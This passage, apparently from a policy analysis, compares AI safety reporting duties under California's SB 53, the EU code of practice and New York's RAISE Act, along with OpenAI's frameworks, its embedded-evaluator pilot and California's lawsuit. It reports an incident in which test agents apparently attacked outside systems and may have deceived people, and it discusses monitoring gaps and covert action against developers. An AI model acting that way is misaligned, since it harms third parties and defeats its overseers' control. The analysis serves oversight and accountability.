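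It is debatable whether the Hugging Face incident would qualify. It began in a cybersecurity test, but the test was not meant to make the agents attack OpenAI's own controls, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived anyone. If the incident did qualify, and OpenAI discovered it on July 5, when the company began treating it as a security incident, the deadline was July 20.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that omits a required document, makes a materially false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The legislature's analysis shows that an earlier version set the maximum at $10 million. A California Assembly analysis describes a draft with an even more important provision, since removed, that required yearly outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols.

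Employees can also give the state evidence. Companies may not prevent staff responsible for managing critical safety risks from reporting a substantial danger or a violation to the authorities, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also give these staff a way to report anonymously within the company. The late amendments removed contractors from these protections. Employees in other roles can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

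### The European code and New York's RAISE Act

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. As OpenAI applies the code's update rule, a risky new integration can require a revised report even if the model's weights stay the same. This makes the rule better suited to agents than SB 53 is.

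Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects the risk has changed. It applies its legal risk process mainly to released models, but includes internal models "in some cases", where the danger is that a model will get around oversight.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

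New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act's transparency duties take effect on January 1, 2027 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). The amended text closely follows SB 53, with the same triggers for a transparency report and the same definition of catastrophic risk (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

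New York is stricter in several ways. Developers must describe their practices "in detail". They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred, so OpenAI would have to report an incident it recognized on July 5 by July 8. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the summaries on internal use and must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one.

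Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, and help pay for the office. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file.

| | California | European Union | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that require a report | New frontier model or substantially modified version | New model in scope; an update if the grounds for accepting its risk no longer hold | Same as California |
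| New tools with the same weights | No specific rule | Update if they materially undermine those grounds | No specific rule |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | In some cases, as OpenAI applies the code | Confidential summaries, every three months unless the office agrees otherwise |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

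### How OpenAI meets these duties

OpenAI meets the Californian and European duties mainly through its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. California law requires OpenAI to follow this framework. In Europe, it is only the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework, so officials there may see commitments that the public can't. OpenAI does not mention New York in the framework, but much of it should also meet that state's rules.

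The Safety and Security Model Report serves as both the European report and California's transparency report. OpenAI also keeps an incident response plan to decide what it must report to the authorities. It reviews the framework at least once a year and presents material changes to its board's safety committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary. It publishes its reasons for them within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it weakens a promise in the framework.

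The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy for the most serious risks, and its scope is different.

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those that could plausibly reach a threshold, regardless of legal computing limits | Those that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on training compute |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
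| Subjects | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological risks, manipulation and wider loss of control |
| Agents used only inside OpenAI | Covered if they substantially advance the capability frontier | Covered in some cases, for risks from getting around oversight |
| Highest capability level | Halt to development until OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards | No automatic halt; development may continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |

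OpenAI's definition of harm differs slightly from California's. SB 53 counts serious injuries, but OpenAI mentions only "greater than 50 fatalities". OpenAI gives that figure as an example, so its framework could still cover an attack that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody. OpenAI's definition would be clearer if it used the law's wording.

The last row of the table shows a more important difference. The Frontier Governance Framework defines its highest cyber tier almost the same way the Preparedness Framework defines Critical, but only the Preparedness Framework requires a halt. OpenAI probably did not follow the wording of that rule with Astra, and it is unclear whether California could enforce it. The state could argue that it can, because OpenAI writes that the two frameworks together describe its practices. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about how a company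 manages catastrophic risk, so a false claim to have followed the Preparedness Framework could itself violate the law, unless OpenAI made it reasonably and in good faith.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

These laws rely mostly on reports that companies write about themselves, and checking those reports requires seeing the underlying evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

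In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organizations. Its terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

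| Organization | What it will examine | Access and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
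| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, run records and monitoring data; METR sets priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected tests and safety case documents |

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

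OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Anthropic has gone further, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

The objection about Slack is a good one, because an assessor who receives only the files it requests has to know what to ask for, and employees' conversations often reveal problems that appear in no formal document. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Better tools for studying models would improve safety, but work done mainly for OpenAI's own researchers provides less independent scrutiny.

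Transluce published the fullest terms for disputes. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

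Apollo and Transluce will both write public reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

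Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal. Under these terms, Transluce could have warned the board's committee about such a model through the unredacted report the committee receives, but it could not have published its results.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a security flaw if the delay has a firm limit.

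### The preparedness team and California's lawsuit

Outside assessors still depend on OpenAI's staff for much of their evidence, so it matters whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, according to a Financial Times report that Constantin relayed in August. OpenAI reportedly divided this work among senior staff in existing teams, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. It reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

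OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, different leaders are responsible for different risks, so the dispute is partly over what counts as a team. For compliance, it matters more whether somebody examines dangers that span more than one leader's area, such as an agent that uses its hacking skills to tamper with AI research. In May, the Frontier Governance Framework listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. An outsider could start by asking who holds that post and who signs the combined risk assessment.

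California sued OpenAI on November 16, the day the company announced its assessment pilot. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot" and says monitoring was lacking because the company underestimated the model's abilities.

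That explanation could help either side. An honest underestimate of the model's capability makes the attack look less foreseeable. But OpenAI already treated any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, which was a good reason to monitor the model anyway. Publishing every document SB 53 requires would not by itself defeat a claim like this, because the law leaves a company's other legal duties in place.

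### Binding rules and company judgment

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to write, publish and follow their own rules, but neither law sets a capability threshold or specifies a safeguard. A company can now face a penalty for breaking its legally required framework, which partly answers the objection by Coggins and colleagues that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework guarantees nothing.

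It also gives companies a reason to promise less. A prosecutor can easily show that a company violated a framework requiring 30,000 sessions without a serious incident before wider release, but a requirement for "sufficient" evidence is much harder to enforce. New York's demand for detail should help, but only if the state is willing to reject vague frameworks.

The American penalties are small. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of it. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the same fine is 0.01 percent, while the AI Act would allow a fine of up to $300 million. Several violations could increase the American total, and a lawsuit can expose internal documents, but the fine alone gives a company little reason to delay a profitable launch.

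There is still a good case for leaving technical choices to companies. A legislature that had fixed a token budget or a list of safeguards in 2025 would probably have had to revise it already. Even SB 53's definition of a frontier model may become outdated, because it depends on training compute. Every year, starting by January 2027, a state agency must therefore recommend any updates to the law's main definitions.

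This argument is no reason to let a company skip an assessment without recording why, or write its release conditions after seeing the results. The law could require the documents in the checklist, with names and dates, and let the company choose the numbers, such as how many clean sessions are enough. Auditors could then check whether the company had followed its own rules. California's abandoned draft delayed audits until 2030 so that the auditing industry could grow. The OpenAI pilot suggests that a few organizations could start sooner if companies gave them enough access.
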